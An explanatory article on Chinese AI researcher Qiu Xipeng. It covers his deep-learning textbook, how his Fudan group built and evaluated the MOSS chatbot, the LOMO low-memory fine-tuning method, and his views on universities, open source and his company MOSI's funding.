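# Qiu Xipeng on AGI, large models and China's path in AI

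## Who is Qiu Xipeng, and what does his textbook teach?

Qiu Xipeng (邱锡鹏) is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. His field is natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. In February 2023, less than three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, his group released MOSS, one of the first Chinese chatbots of the same kind. Since then, interviewers have asked him how such systems work, who can afford to build them and where they will lead. Before MOSS, many Chinese students knew him from his textbook, which explains most of the ideas he takes for granted in his later statements and records what he thought before ChatGPT.

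In NetEase's *独家｜复旦邱锡鹏终于出山，又融10个亿* (2026), a profile with a long interview, Qiu says he first studied a subject outside computing and moved into AI as a graduate student to work on computer vision (getting programs to interpret images). After his doctorate, Fudan kept him on as a teacher, and he switched to language, which he found more interesting. He told this story to rebut a suggestion that he is conservative about business and investors. The university newspaper's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023) gives a compatible outline, with machine learning during the doctorate and language afterwards.

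At Fudan, Qiu devoted a good part of his work to tools for other people. FudanNLP and FastNLP are free, open-source toolkits for processing text. OpenMoss Lab, the research team that Qiu leads and that grew out of the FudanNLP group, lists both among its achievements. Chinese text requires extra work from such software because it has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends. Qiu's publication list includes two 2015 papers on doing this with neural networks. His later papers show that he had been following transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT, for some years before they became famous. They include a 2019 paper on adapting BERT, a language model from Google, a 2020 survey of pre-trained models and a 2022 survey of transformers.

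He is now a professor in Fudan's college of computing and intelligence innovation and a vice dean of the Shanghai Innovation Institution (上海创智学院, or SII), a research and teaching institute. He is also founder and chief scientist of MOSI (模思智能), a company that came out of his team in late 2024, with his student Li Shimin as chief executive.

### The basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, and a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". Repeating this step produces whole answers and, with suitable training, program code or commands to other software. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few Chinese characters. In a multimodal model, which handles sound or pictures as well as text, it may also be a slice of audio or image.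 A NetEase reporter credits Qiu with the Chinese term for token, 词元, which roughly means "word unit".

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. MOSS has 16 billion of them. Pre-training, the long first stage, adjusts the parameters to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever token comes next. A pre-trained model has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is a much shorter stage that continues the training on examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as questions paired with good answers.

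All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. As a rule of thumb, the compute needed for pre-training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times larger that reads ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much. After training, the developers can keep the parameters private or publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, even if its training data and code aren't public. Qiu's group usually uses the term "open source", which Fudan University explains as making both the code and the parameters public.

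Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks. The term is loose, so readers have to check what Qiu means each time he uses it.

Researchers use the word "alignment" for two unrelated things. In AI safety, it means making a model act on human intentions and values. The MOSS abstract on Qiu's publication list uses it more or less this way, for the last stage of training, after fine-tuning. Cross-modal alignment means matching sounds, images and video with language inside one model. OpenMoss Lab lists "unified multimodal generation and alignment" among its interests, and almost certainly means the cross-modal kind.

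### The dandelion book

Qiu (2021) traces *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (神经网络与深度学习) to a course that Fudan's computer science school opened in 2015. He writes that no systematic account of deep learning existed at the time, so he wrote lecture notes and put them online. Readers encouraged him, though he now sees many mistakes in the notes. In early 2016 an editor from China Machine Press began visiting to ask for a book. The book took four more years, partly because the field moved so fast that he had to keep revising finished chapters. In the preface, he says that the author of an ideal book has his own theory and can reinterpret everyone's methods within it, and that this book falls short of this ideal.

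The preface is dated 31 March 2020, and the print edition came out that year. The text stayed free online throughout. Its public repository dates from September 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and the free version of 18 May 2021 runs to more than 400 pages. The book's account, nndl, on the code-sharing site GitHub also holds exercises and the code for a companion volume, *Cases and Practice* (案例与实践), written for PaddlePaddle, the deep-learning software of the Chinese company Baidu. The account has no second edition, and the repository for the main text last changed in October 2022.

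Readers call it the "dandelion book" (蒲公英书). NetEase reports that more than 100 Chinese universities use it as a textbook. That figure is plausible but unproven, because the reporter gives no source and neither Qiu nor the publisher seems to have released a count. Individual cases are easier to confirm. For example, Soochow University's *《神经网络与深度学习》课程教学大纲* (2023), a syllabus, sets the book for a 36-hour core course for AI students. About 17,700 people have starred the free text on GitHub, which is a lot for a textbook in Chinese, though stars measure interest more than teaching.

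The book has three parts and fifteen chapters, with appendices on the mathematics. Part one covers machine learning in general and simple linear models. Part two covers the main kinds of neural network, how to train them, attention and memory, and learning without labels. Part three is harder and covers probabilistic models, networks that generate images, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and the generation of sequences such as sentences. Part two is titled 基础模型, "basic models", a phrase Chinese writers now also use for "foundation models", the large pre-trained systems that others build on. Part two is not about those systems.

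### Credit assignment, with numbers

Qiu opens his introduction to deep learning with the credit assignment problem, a name he takes from a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a deep model, data pass through many components in sequence, and each alters what the next receives, so the final result doesn't show how much each component contributed. Qiu illustrates this with the board game Go, asking which moves won a finished game and which lost it. Most other introductions start from the brain, which Qiu covers later, or from a list of successes.

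His Chinese term, 贡献度分配, means assigning "contribution", which is more neutral than credit or blame. The science writer Ananthaswamy argues in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* that blame is the better word, since training starts from an error and divides it among the parameters. Qiu describes deep learning as the kind of learning in which the credit assignment problem has to be dealt with, and says neural networks dominate the field because they happen to have a good way of doing so, backpropagation. This is a little narrower than claiming that deep learning solves credit assignment.

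Backpropagation runs the network forwards, sends the error backwards, and then updates the parameters. Chapter 4 has a network small enough to calculate by hand, with one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights. Its task is to turn the input 1 into the output 1. Qiu passes each value through an S-shaped curve, which is left out here to make the arithmetic easier. Suppose the first weight starts at 0.25 and the second at 2.

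In the forward pass, the hidden unit gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the output is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The target is 1, so the output is 0.5 too low, and the squared error is 0.25.

The backward pass starts from the squared error, (1 − y)², where y is the output. Its slope is −2(1 − y), which is −1 at y = 0.5, so raising the output slightly lowers the squared error by about the same amount. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 0.25, so its slope is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. The first weight's slope is −1 times the second weight, which is 2, times the input, which is 1, giving −2.

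**Update.** Each weight moves against its slope by a small fraction of that slope. This fraction, the learning rate, is 0.1 here. The first weight rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the second from 2 to 2.025. The new output is 0.45 × 2.025, or about 0.91, so the shortfall drops from 0.5 to about 0.09.

The first weight moved eight times as far as the second because each weight changes in proportion to its influence on the output. At the start, adding 0.01 to the first weight raises the output by 0.02, while adding 0.01 to the second raises it by 0.0025.

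One could find the same slopes by brute force, changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network. Qiu calculates that this takes about N runs for N weights, and since each run also takes longer as N grows, the total computation rises with N². Backpropagation needs one backward pass however many weights there are, because it starts from a single number, the error. The difference hardly matters with two weights, but for a model the size of MOSS, brute force would take some 16 billion runs for one update.

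The method has a weakness. At every layer it multiplies the backward signal by the slope of the S-shaped curve that Qiu uses, which is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, the curves alone can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its original size, and the early layers then barely learn. Qiu counts this vanishing gradient problem among the main obstacles to neural networks for decades. One simple remedy is to use a function with a steeper slope.

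### Attention, pre-training and what came later

Chapter 8 covers attention, the mechanism central to today's language models. Qiu introduces it with the example of a guest at a noisy cocktail party who follows one conversation. A network first scores each input by comparing it with a query, a list of numbers that represents the information needed. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one and averages the inputs, weighted by those shares. For example, two inputs with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of about 0.88 and 0.12.

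In self-attention every position in a text sends out its own query. Each position also supplies a key, which queries are compared with, and a value, which goes into the average. Qiu writes the whole operation in one line:

H = V · softmax(KᵀQ / √D)

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, D is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Dividing by √D keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that training stalls. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", self-attention lets "was" draw directly on "dog", several words back. Older recurrent networks read word by word and tend to lose such links. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the network needs extra information about position.

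Qiu presents attention as a way to direct limited computing power to what matters. That description fits the simple version of attention better than self-attention, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Qiu knew this, and the Star-Transformer, a 2019 design on his publication list, avoids that growth by routing connections through a shared relay.

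So a student who had worked through the book in 2020 had learned the main component of ChatGPT. But no chapter or section title names pre-trained language models. Chapter 1 presents pre-training as a technique from 2006 for getting deep networks to train at all, one layer at a time, and Qiu remarks that faster chips and more data had made it unnecessary for that purpose. A margin note in chapter 7 adds that pre-training is still widely used, now because it helps models cope with new data. Qiu also published a 26-page survey of pre-trained language models in 2020, so the textbook was behind his own research, as probably happens to any textbook in a field moving this fast.

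In the preface, Qiu wrote that deep learning needs large amounts of labelled data and so learns very differently from people. That judgment was soon outdated. Three years later, his own group pre-trained MOSS on unlabelled English and Chinese text and program code.

Qiu is cautious about general AI in the book. He describes deep learning as a set of techniques that each solve a single problem, not yet a general technology for solving many. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players but could not do simple sums. He wrote in 2020 that general AI was still very hard to reach and that a machine with truly human intelligence looked a long way off. He also recalls that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, and that funding cuts followed.

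None of the fifteen chapters is about safety or the values a system should follow. The closest thing to a warning comes from Wu Lide, Qiu's former supervisor, in a foreword dated August 2019. Wu points out that a network may give accurate results that nobody can explain, which is acceptable for some uses but a serious problem where mistakes have grave consequences. He adds that changing a few parameters, or even one, can badly damage an accurate network. Qiu treats poor explainability as a drawback of neural networks compared with older, rule-based AI, and hopes researchers can combine the two.

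## What did Qiu say he learned from building MOSS?

Qiu traces MOSS back to 2021, when his group began training Chinese models that generate text. His longest interview on the project ran in Fudan University's newspaper on 5 March 2023. In it, he says the group moved on to larger models in 2022, then spent half a year working out how to make one follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI had not published its method for building ChatGPT, so the group worked one out from limited public information. He says much of the design relied on experience and intuition.

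### The Chinese question

The team's most exciting day came just before the Spring Festival of 2023. Pandaily's *Fudan University Team Introduces ChatGPT-like Model MOSS* gives the date as 19 January. Sun Tianxiang, a doctoral student and the main developer, typed a question in Chinese, and the model answered correctly in English. Chinese made up less than 0.1% of its training data at the time. Qiu said that nobody had taught the model to translate, and that he was too excited to sleep that night.

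The result is interesting, but "less than 0.1%" could still be a lot of Chinese. The January model was CodeGen, a code-writing model from the American company Salesforce, which the group had fine-tuned on about 400,000 conversations. Going by the figures in Sun, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), *MOSS: An Open Conversational Large Language Model*, CodeGen had already been trained on about 577 billion tokens. A thousandth of that is more than half a billion tokens, enough to pick up a fair amount of Chinese. Sun says in EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!* (2023) that the training data contained no Chinese, but this probably refers only to the conversations. So the model had seen some Chinese, and the surprise was that it could connect a Chinese question to things it had learned in English. The result also rests on a single question, and the newspaper doesn't give its wording.

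The group later relied on this kind of transfer. Sun and colleagues write that the finished base model could state facts in Chinese that its training text contained only in English. They give no test or figure for this, so it is best read as an observation.

### A launch, a crash and a "smart kid"

MOSS is named after the quantum computer in the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth II*. It went online on 20 February 2023 and crashed within hours under the traffic. The next day the team closed it to the general public and apologised, according to Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023). In their statement, they called MOSS "still a very immature model" and said an academic lab could not build a model nearly as capable as ChatGPT. The team replaced open access with an invitation list.

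Two weeks later Qiu was more upbeat. He told the university newspaper that MOSS showed China would not need as long to catch up as people had said. He compared the model to a "smart kid" (聪明的小孩) who was not yet good at writing poems or solving problems but immediately understood things that had seemed out of reach. His six-year-old daughter had chatted with it happily for a long time. He also thought it could develop into a general framework for AGI, and that AGI might be five to ten years away.

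The comparison let Qiu separate what a model knows from how well it learns. He admitted that MOSS got facts wrong more often than ChatGPT, and attributed this to its smaller size and more limited user interaction. He argued that most facts are rare, so a model that lacks them has not yet been exposed to them, and that more text, more parameters or an outside database can fill the gap. He wanted people to judge MOSS on understanding, learning and thinking, and said its logic was "actually quite good", as translated in Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023). In the same article, Sun said more bluntly that the answers were uneven, especially in Chinese, and that the next version had to improve the worst ones.

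Reporters usually compare MOSS's 16 billion parameters with 175 billion for ChatGPT. The second number is the size of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's size, and Sun and colleagues list it as unknown.

### How the group built it

Qiu described the work as "end-to-end", meaning that the group went from nothing to a model that can converse. That overstates it a little, because they started from CodeGen. OpenMOSS's model card for *moss-moon-003-base* says they added 100 billion tokens of Chinese and 20 billion of English, bringing the total to about 700 billion. It gives the computation as 6.67 × 10²² operations, which matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 16 billion × 700 billion). The computation figure therefore includes CodeGen's earlier training, and the group's own training accounted for about a sixth of the tokens.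 Pre-training took two months on 128 Nvidia A100 chips from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Most of the dialogue data came from OpenAI's models. For the February version, MOSS 002, the group wrote 188 example prompts by hand and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand them into more than a million, then write the conversations. The model was a poor source of harmful requests because it had been trained to avoid them, so the group used 38,873 hostile prompts that people had written to test models at the American company Anthropic. Those prompts were all in English, so the version released to the Chinese public had no hostile Chinese prompts in its training data.

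The public test then supplied about 100,000 real prompts. The group picked about 10,000 as seeds and used a newer OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to generate about 1.1 million conversations for MOSS 003, the April version. About 75,000 of these concerned harmlessness and only 5,000 concerned honesty, which mainly meant that MOSS should get facts about itself right, such as its name and developer. The mix of conversations differs from real use in Sun and colleagues' own tables, although they describe the two distributions as the same. Role-playing accounts for 5% of the real requests and 23% of the training conversations, while factual questions, which make up more than half of real use, have no category of their own in the training data.

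The last stage taught the model to tell good answers from bad. For each of 113,000 conversations the group collected six replies from models of very different quality, and GPT-4 chose the better one in each of the 15 possible pairs. A preference model then learned to give the winner a higher score r than the loser, by minimising

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the winner scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way. The preference model picked the right reply 96.6% of the time, which the paper puts down to the large differences in quality.

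Most labs would next have used reinforcement learning, which requires keeping extra models in memory. Qiu's group instead labelled each of 100,000 training replies with a quality score from 0 to 100 and fine-tuned MOSS on them. In use, the score is always set to 100. The method is cheap and rather neat, but it relies on GPT-4 to judge quality. In March Qiu had said that giving MOSS values would mean bringing in professionals to help. A year later, the group wrote in its paper that managing without human annotation, which it could not afford, was an advantage.

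The group had hoped to release everything by the end of March 2023 but released only part of it, about three weeks late. The code has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The data licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, rules out commercial use, and the licence for the parameters, AGPL 3.0, requires anyone who offers a modified version to share the changes. Companies also had to sign a form, at no charge. The card still lists the final models, which include the preference stage, as coming "in the near future", so the versions it offers for download lack that stage.

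### One calculator call

MOSS 003 also came in a version that could use four plugins: a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the perimeter of a pentagon with sides of 120, 80, 150, 180 and 240 cm.

The software inserts a short text before the question, with a notice that the calculator is on and instructions for calling it. The model first writes an internal note that this is a calculation and that it should add the sides. It then writes the command Calculate("120+80+150+180+240") and stops. A separate program reads the command, turns it into Python code, runs it in a closed environment and gets 770. The program pastes this result into the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes the reply, 770 cm.

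The model produces text in a fixed format, and ordinary software does the addition and pastes in the result. To teach the format, the group generated several hundred thousand example conversations (about 300,000 according to the model card, 650,000 according to the paper), and mixed in cases where a plugin was available but unnecessary. They also left the pasted results out of what the model learned to predict, so that it would not pick up the messy text of web pages.

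The group then tested whether the model called a plugin when it should, using questions it had not seen in training.

| Plugin | Called when switched on | Called when switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 99.3% | 3.9% |
| Calculator | 89.2% | 28.7% |
| Equation solver | 52.3% | 7.7% |

The right-hand column matters less than it seems, because the software can ignore a call to a plugin that is off. The model was weakest with the equation solver, missing almost half the questions that needed it. Access to the plugins clearly raised accuracy on 1,000 factual questions, 500 calculations and 300 equation problems, but the model still skipped plugins it needed or passed them the wrong numbers.

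### Did MOSS get better?

In July 2023 Qiu told *Wenhui Daily*, a Shanghai newspaper, that MOSS had improved a good deal since February, mainly in logic, harmlessness and usefulness. Readers can check part of this claim against the MOSS paper.

The evidence is strongest for usefulness. On 1,200 real user prompts kept out of training, the April model (before the preference stage) beat the February one 71% of the time and lost 17%. It won 27% of its comparisons with gpt-3.5-turbo, tied 32% and lost 41%. That is a respectable result for a university model, although gpt-3.5-turbo had also written the April model's training conversations. Sun and colleagues call their evaluations automatic but don't say what chose the winners. The preference stage added little. In each comparison between the fine-tuned model, the labelled version and a version trained with reinforcement learning, wins, ties and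 losses all fell between 27% and 42%.

For harmlessness, MOSS produced less toxic text than GPT-3, InstructGPT, LLaMA and Alpaca on RealToxicityPrompts, a test that gives a model the start of a sentence and rates how offensive the continuation is. This shows that MOSS's text was fairly inoffensive by the standards of early 2023, but it doesn't directly measure progress since February. The test also doesn't cover whether a model will help someone do harm.

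The claim about logic has the weakest support. No test in the paper compares the reasoning of the two versions. The closest is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which the fine-tuned model did better than its base model and about as well as an average human rater, who scores roughly 35%. Guessing gives 25%. According to the model card, the group still planned to improve reasoning with a larger base model and special training in mathematics. Qiu had spoken in March of growing MOSS to 50 or 100 billion parameters, but the model in the 2024 paper still has 16 billion.

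### Was it the first in China?

MOSS was the first ChatGPT-style model that a major Chinese institution opened to the public. Qian (2023), in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing*, uses "first" in roughly this sense and presents the release as a win over Baidu and others. The timeline in the MOSS paper is consistent with this, since it places ChatGLM on 13 March, Baidu's ERNIE Bot on 16 March and Alibaba's Qwen on 11 April, all after MOSS. TechNode's *Fudan University's ChatGPT-like platform MOSS crashes due to high demand* (2023) also reported that people saw MOSS as ChatGPT's first Chinese rival. These accounts leave out ChatYuan, a much smaller chatbot that the Hangzhou start-up Yuanyu had opened briefly a few weeks earlier.

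China Daily (2023) went further and called MOSS the first large-scale conversational language model in China, but Chinese researchers had already trained large dialogue models, such as the EVA series. MOSS also wasn't entirely home-grown. Sun rejected claims that it was a copy of ChatGPT or a fine-tuned LLaMA (Meta's open-weight model), noting that neither LLaMA nor gpt-3.5-turbo was available when the group finished training MOSS 002. He was right about that version, but MOSS 002 had learned conversation from another OpenAI model, and MOSS 003 did use gpt-3.5-turbo.

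### When could it use tools?

In an October 2026 interview with the investment news site ChinaVenture (投中网), republished by NetEase, Qiu says that the first model his group released as MOSS could already call tools, including a calculator for mathematics problems. If he means the February launch, he is mistaken, because in March 2023 he described tools as something to add later and expected them to become the main difference from ChatGPT. According to Sun, the plugin data arrived with MOSS 003, which the paper's timeline dates to 19 April and *Wenhui Daily* to 20 April.

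He may have meant the first model that people could download. If so, he is right, because the April release included the plugin version. In the same answer he calls these ideas far ahead of their time. They were early, but Sun and colleagues say they took the approach from Toolformer, a system that taught a language model to call tools.

### Dropping the old work

In the same interview, Qiu responded to the suggestion that he was too cautious. As part of his answer, he explained how his group came to build MOSS so early. Well before the launch, he had told his students to put down their "academic baggage" and move to large models, even if they were doing very well on an established task.

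Qiu was recalling this more than three years later, and the account flatters him, but it fits the older record. In March 2023 he said that more than 30 of the lab's students were doing research related to base models, and that eight students made up the MOSS team. The paper also describes the group following this advice in its own work. The group first tried to build a general assistant on purely Chinese models, including CPT, which Qiu had helped create, and ran into serious difficulties. It then switched to a foreign model trained mostly on English and code, and added Chinese afterwards. The January test, run between the first attempt and the switch, gave the group an early sign that switching could work.

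## Can universities compete with companies, and what path does Qiu see for China?

In March 2023, less than two weeks after the MOSS launch, Qiu thought universities could compete with companies if they pursued a different goal. He told Lin Shujuan (*Chinese chatbot to be made open source*, 2023) that industry might care more about a model's initial performance, while his group cared more about the next generation and how to reach AGI. He said academics could surpass OpenAI only by looking further ahead than it did. He saw following ChatGPT's route as a way to prove that China was not behind in technique, but he did not want to stop at a model with similar abilities.

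This argument is better than it may sound from a group whose chatbot had just crashed. A follower that tries to match today's best product will probably finish after the leader has moved on. Companies often have to try anyway, because customers compare what is on sale now. Professors have no customers, so they can spend two years on a problem that isn't tied to a product.

People inside Chinese companies later described similar pressure. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates talks from a January summit in Beijing. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there that meeting delivery requirements used the vast majority of his side's compute. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said Chinese researchers still preferred safe problems. He said they could work out pre-training within months because others had shown it was possible, but hesitated over open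 questions such as long-term memory.

Lin Junyang also raised the best objection to Qiu's argument. He said that OpenAI and its American rivals put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research. If so, OpenAI, which Qiu hoped to out-think, was already working on what comes next and had far more chips to test its ideas on.

Qiu's best example of a university competing with companies is his group's work on speech. In the October 2026 interview on NetEase, he says that after MOSS his group built the first language model to understand speech directly, a year before OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model, SpeechGPT, dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024, so the gap is about a year, though that doesn't establish that SpeechGPT was the first. The example is good evidence that a university can spot a direction early, but much weaker evidence that it can stay ahead, since OpenAI turned the idea into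 a mass product.

### One model for many firms

In March 2023 Qiu also argued for open source. Once MOSS was public, he said, small and medium-sized companies could build specialised products on it, such as customer service, smart home devices and AI lawyers. Pre-training is the expensive part of building a model, and one group can do it once for everyone. A firm then pays only to fine-tune the model on examples from its own trade and to run it.

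Qiu told *Wenhui Daily* that by July several hundred companies had applied to use MOSS, in fields including finance, medicine and education, and that most of those that sent comments wanted it tuned further for their field. But he said in the same interview that China still lacked a "killer app" that really made people more efficient.

A government research institute had counted 79 Chinese models with at least a billion parameters by the end of May 2023. Qiu found their underlying techniques, architecture and abilities much alike, and none struck him as special. He wanted applications to drive the technology, as they had in China's mobile internet. He also wanted China to develop its own technology from top to bottom and match it to Chinese hardware, so that nobody could cut off the supply at any stage. He said Shanghai suited this plan because it had companies working at every stage.

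In 2023 Qiu pictured a university giving a model to companies. Chinese open models did spread, but companies supplied most of the important ones. Lin Junyang recalled that a junior colleague at his company persuaded him to release a small Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, because many students could not afford experiments on one with 7 billion.

Openness has not settled the contest with the United States either. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, told the Beijing summit that the gap might even be widening, because most American models are closed and comparing only open releases makes China look closer than it is.

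### What a training machine costs

In July 2023, Qiu said that optimising a model with around ten billion parameters had taken several Nvidia A100 chips, and that a single machine cost more than a million yuan, which an ordinary research institution could not afford. If each machine held eight chips, as is common, the 128 chips that Qiu's group borrowed to pre-train MOSS would fill 16 machines and cost more than 16 million yuan to buy.

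Companies are short of compute too. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, estimated that the US might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China.

Qiu's answer in July was to make training cheaper. A month earlier, his group had published a method called LOMO (low-memory optimization). He said it cut the memory needed for training to 10.8% of the previous level and could fine-tune all 65 billion parameters of a model on one machine with consumer graphics cards.

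### How LOMO saves memory

The problem is what a chip has to hold while it trains. The standard method, Adam (the paper uses a variant called AdamW), keeps several numbers for every parameter. The parameter and its gradient (its slope) take 2 bytes each. Adam adds a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of its past gradients and a running average of their squares, at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs

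7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB

before it has read any text. The parameters alone take 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources*, set out to get close to the second number. Qiu is the last-named author.

Lv and colleagues first replaced Adam with plain gradient descent (SGD), which needs no running averages. Researchers had mostly avoided SGD for large models because it works poorly on steep, uneven error surfaces. Lv's team argues that fine-tuning is easier because the pre-trained model's parameters are already in a good region and need to change only a little, and the surface around a large model is probably smooth.

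They back this with a short derivation. Let θ be the weights, α the learning rate, and g₁ and g₂ the gradients for two training examples. One step on both examples together gives

θ − α[g₁(θ) + g₂(θ)]

while two steps, one after the other, give

θ − α[g₁(θ) + g₂(θ₁)]

where θ₁ stands for the weights after the first step. On a smooth surface a small step hardly changes the gradient, so g₂(θ₁) is nearly g₂(θ) and the two results nearly agree. Many small steps then behave like one step on a larger batch, which is more stable. The argument depends on the smoothness it assumes, and Lv and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees SGD will match modern optimizers.

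The method is named for its second change. Training software normally computes all the gradients, stores them, and then updates all the weights. LOMO updates each block of weights as soon as its gradient is ready, then deletes the gradient before moving to the next block. In the textbook network, it would change the second weight from 2 to 2.025, discard that weight's slope, and move to the first weight. To match ordinary gradient descent, the first weight's slope still has to be computed using the second weight's old value, 2.

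Lv and colleagues measured the memory for LLaMA-7B, a Meta model, in gigabytes:

| Method | Parameters | Gradients | Optimizer state | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 12.55 | 12.55 | 75.31 | 1.79 | 102.20 |
| SGD | 12.55 | 12.55 | 25.10 | 1.79 | 51.99 |
| LOMO | 12.55 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 14.58 |

The figures are a little below the round sums because the model actually has about 6.7 billion parameters and the paper reports memory in binary gigabytes. The 0.24 GB is the gradient of the largest single block of weights. Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, would take 45.61 GB, but in all three rows an older technique discards most of them and recomputes them when needed.

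In this table, LOMO needs 14.3% of AdamW's memory, not the 10.8% that Qiu quoted. His figure fits a different test in the same paper, in which AdamW spread the model over eight cards at 15.76 GB each and LOMO used 13.61 GB on one. Both comparisons are fair, but the table isolates the method better. LOMO was also faster in the eight-card test, processing 770 tokens a second on its single card, against about 540 for the eight AdamW cards together, which lost time passing data to one another.

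Training software often checks the overall size of all the gradients and shrinks them if they are too large. LOMO can't do this in a single backward pass because it deletes gradients early and never has them all at once. One solution is to cap each number separately, but this can change the direction of the step. With a cap of 1.0, for example, (1.3, 0.8) becomes (1.0, 0.8). The other is to run the backward pass twice, first to measure the gradients and then to update the model, which uses no more memory but takes longer.

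### What it leaves unsolved

In the paper's tests, LOMO was trained on 1,000 examples per task and beat LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, by an average of 0.7 to 2.8 points across six language tasks, depending on model size. But the paper has no comparison of answer quality with full fine-tuning under Adam, the method LOMO replaces. The follow-up, *AdaLomo* (2023), reports that LOMO lags behind Adam, mainly because it drops the running average of squared gradients, which lets Adam give every weight its own step size. AdaLomo restores the separate step sizes while keeping memory use low.

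Pre-training is the larger gap. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, says that LOMO's value lies in making a kind of fine-tuning possible on limited hardware, and that it was not primarily designed to beat AdamW in large-scale pre-training. LOMO saves memory but hardly any computation. On eight RTX 3090 cards, the 65-billion-parameter model processed about 39 tokens a second. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens took 3.6 hours, which is practical. At the same speed, the 120 billion tokens that Qiu's group added in pre-training MOSS would take about 96 years.

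LOMO let small labs adapt large models that someone else had paid to pre-train. This is useful and fits Qiu's case for open source, but it doesn't let a university build the next base model. A company made the comparable advance in pre-training. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, told the Beijing summit that the Muon optimizer had doubled his team's token efficiency and that the team had trained a trillion-parameter model stably.

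University computing had improved by late 2026, mostly for running models. In November, Fudan University's *复旦师生专属，每周一亿Token免费用！* (2026) announced free access for staff and students to models on a campus cluster of Chinese-made chips, with an initial allowance of 100 million tokens per person per week. Unpublished data and patent drafts can stay on the campus network. The cluster is a small piece of the domestic hardware chain Qiu had asked for in 2023. However, the three models available at launch came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and the announcement does not mention pre-training. By a rough estimate, using one person's full weekly allowance on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about a two-thousandth of the computation that Qiu's group used for its own part of MOSS's pre-training.

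### Turning down investors

In 2023, Qiu could have tried to ease the shortage by raising money from investors. Fudan University's newspaper reported offers of investment on the day MOSS launched, and Qiu recalls that nearly all the leading investment firms came to see him. He talked to them briefly and did not follow up.

He gives several reasons in the 2026 interview. The industry was not mature enough to make products from models. He was sure that models that only generate text were not the future, and he wanted a relaxed setting to work on pre-training and on handling text, sound and images together. Raising money immediately would also have pushed the team to work at a commercial pace too early. He thought AI needed some patient capital, from investors willing to wait years for a return.

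Some of the investors wanted a "Chinese OpenAI", and Qiu replied that this is not as simple as copying. According to the reporter's account in the interview article, he had in mind an arrangement in which Fudan and the Shanghai Innovation Institution train people and do basic research, a company turns the research into products, and data from real users then improve the models. OpenAI itself began as a non-profit research lab and set up a commercial arm in 2019, largely to pay for compute.

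By late 2024 Qiu thought conditions had changed. Base models understood, reasoned and generated better, and they cost less to run. Open source let a start-up use part of that progress directly, and AI could now be put into glasses, earphones, cars and robots. Qiu gave this account two years later, on the day his company announced a funding round, so it probably makes the decision look more orderly than it was. He admits that some of the old problems remain. He says a model that only answers questions cannot really succeed commercially and has to become one that carries out tasks.

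The company, MOSI, was founded in November 2024. People tend to group it with the "NeoLabs", start-ups built around research, because it keeps close ties with Fudan. Qiu rejects the label, saying that "research itself is not a business model" (研究本身并不是一个商业模式). MOSI sells access to its speech and video models, runs an audio tool for creators, and is trying out products for cars, education and customer service.

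### MOSI's money

On 12 October 2026 MOSI announced that it had raised more than 1 billion yuan, about half a year after it disclosed a first round of several hundred million. The interview article says the new round opened in May, drew dozens of offers and closed in August. MOSI preferred investors that moved quickly and had useful industry connections.

Huakong Fund (华控基金) led the round. Lü Zhetong (吕哲彤) writes in *押注全模态实时交互，模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资* that several other investors have local state backing in Shanghai, including the Shanghai Science and Technology Innovation Fund, Xuhui Capital and the Lingang Ceyuan fund. This public money may be the patient capital Qiu wanted, but it is hard to tell because MOSI has not published its valuation, the size of the stake it sold or who sits on its board.

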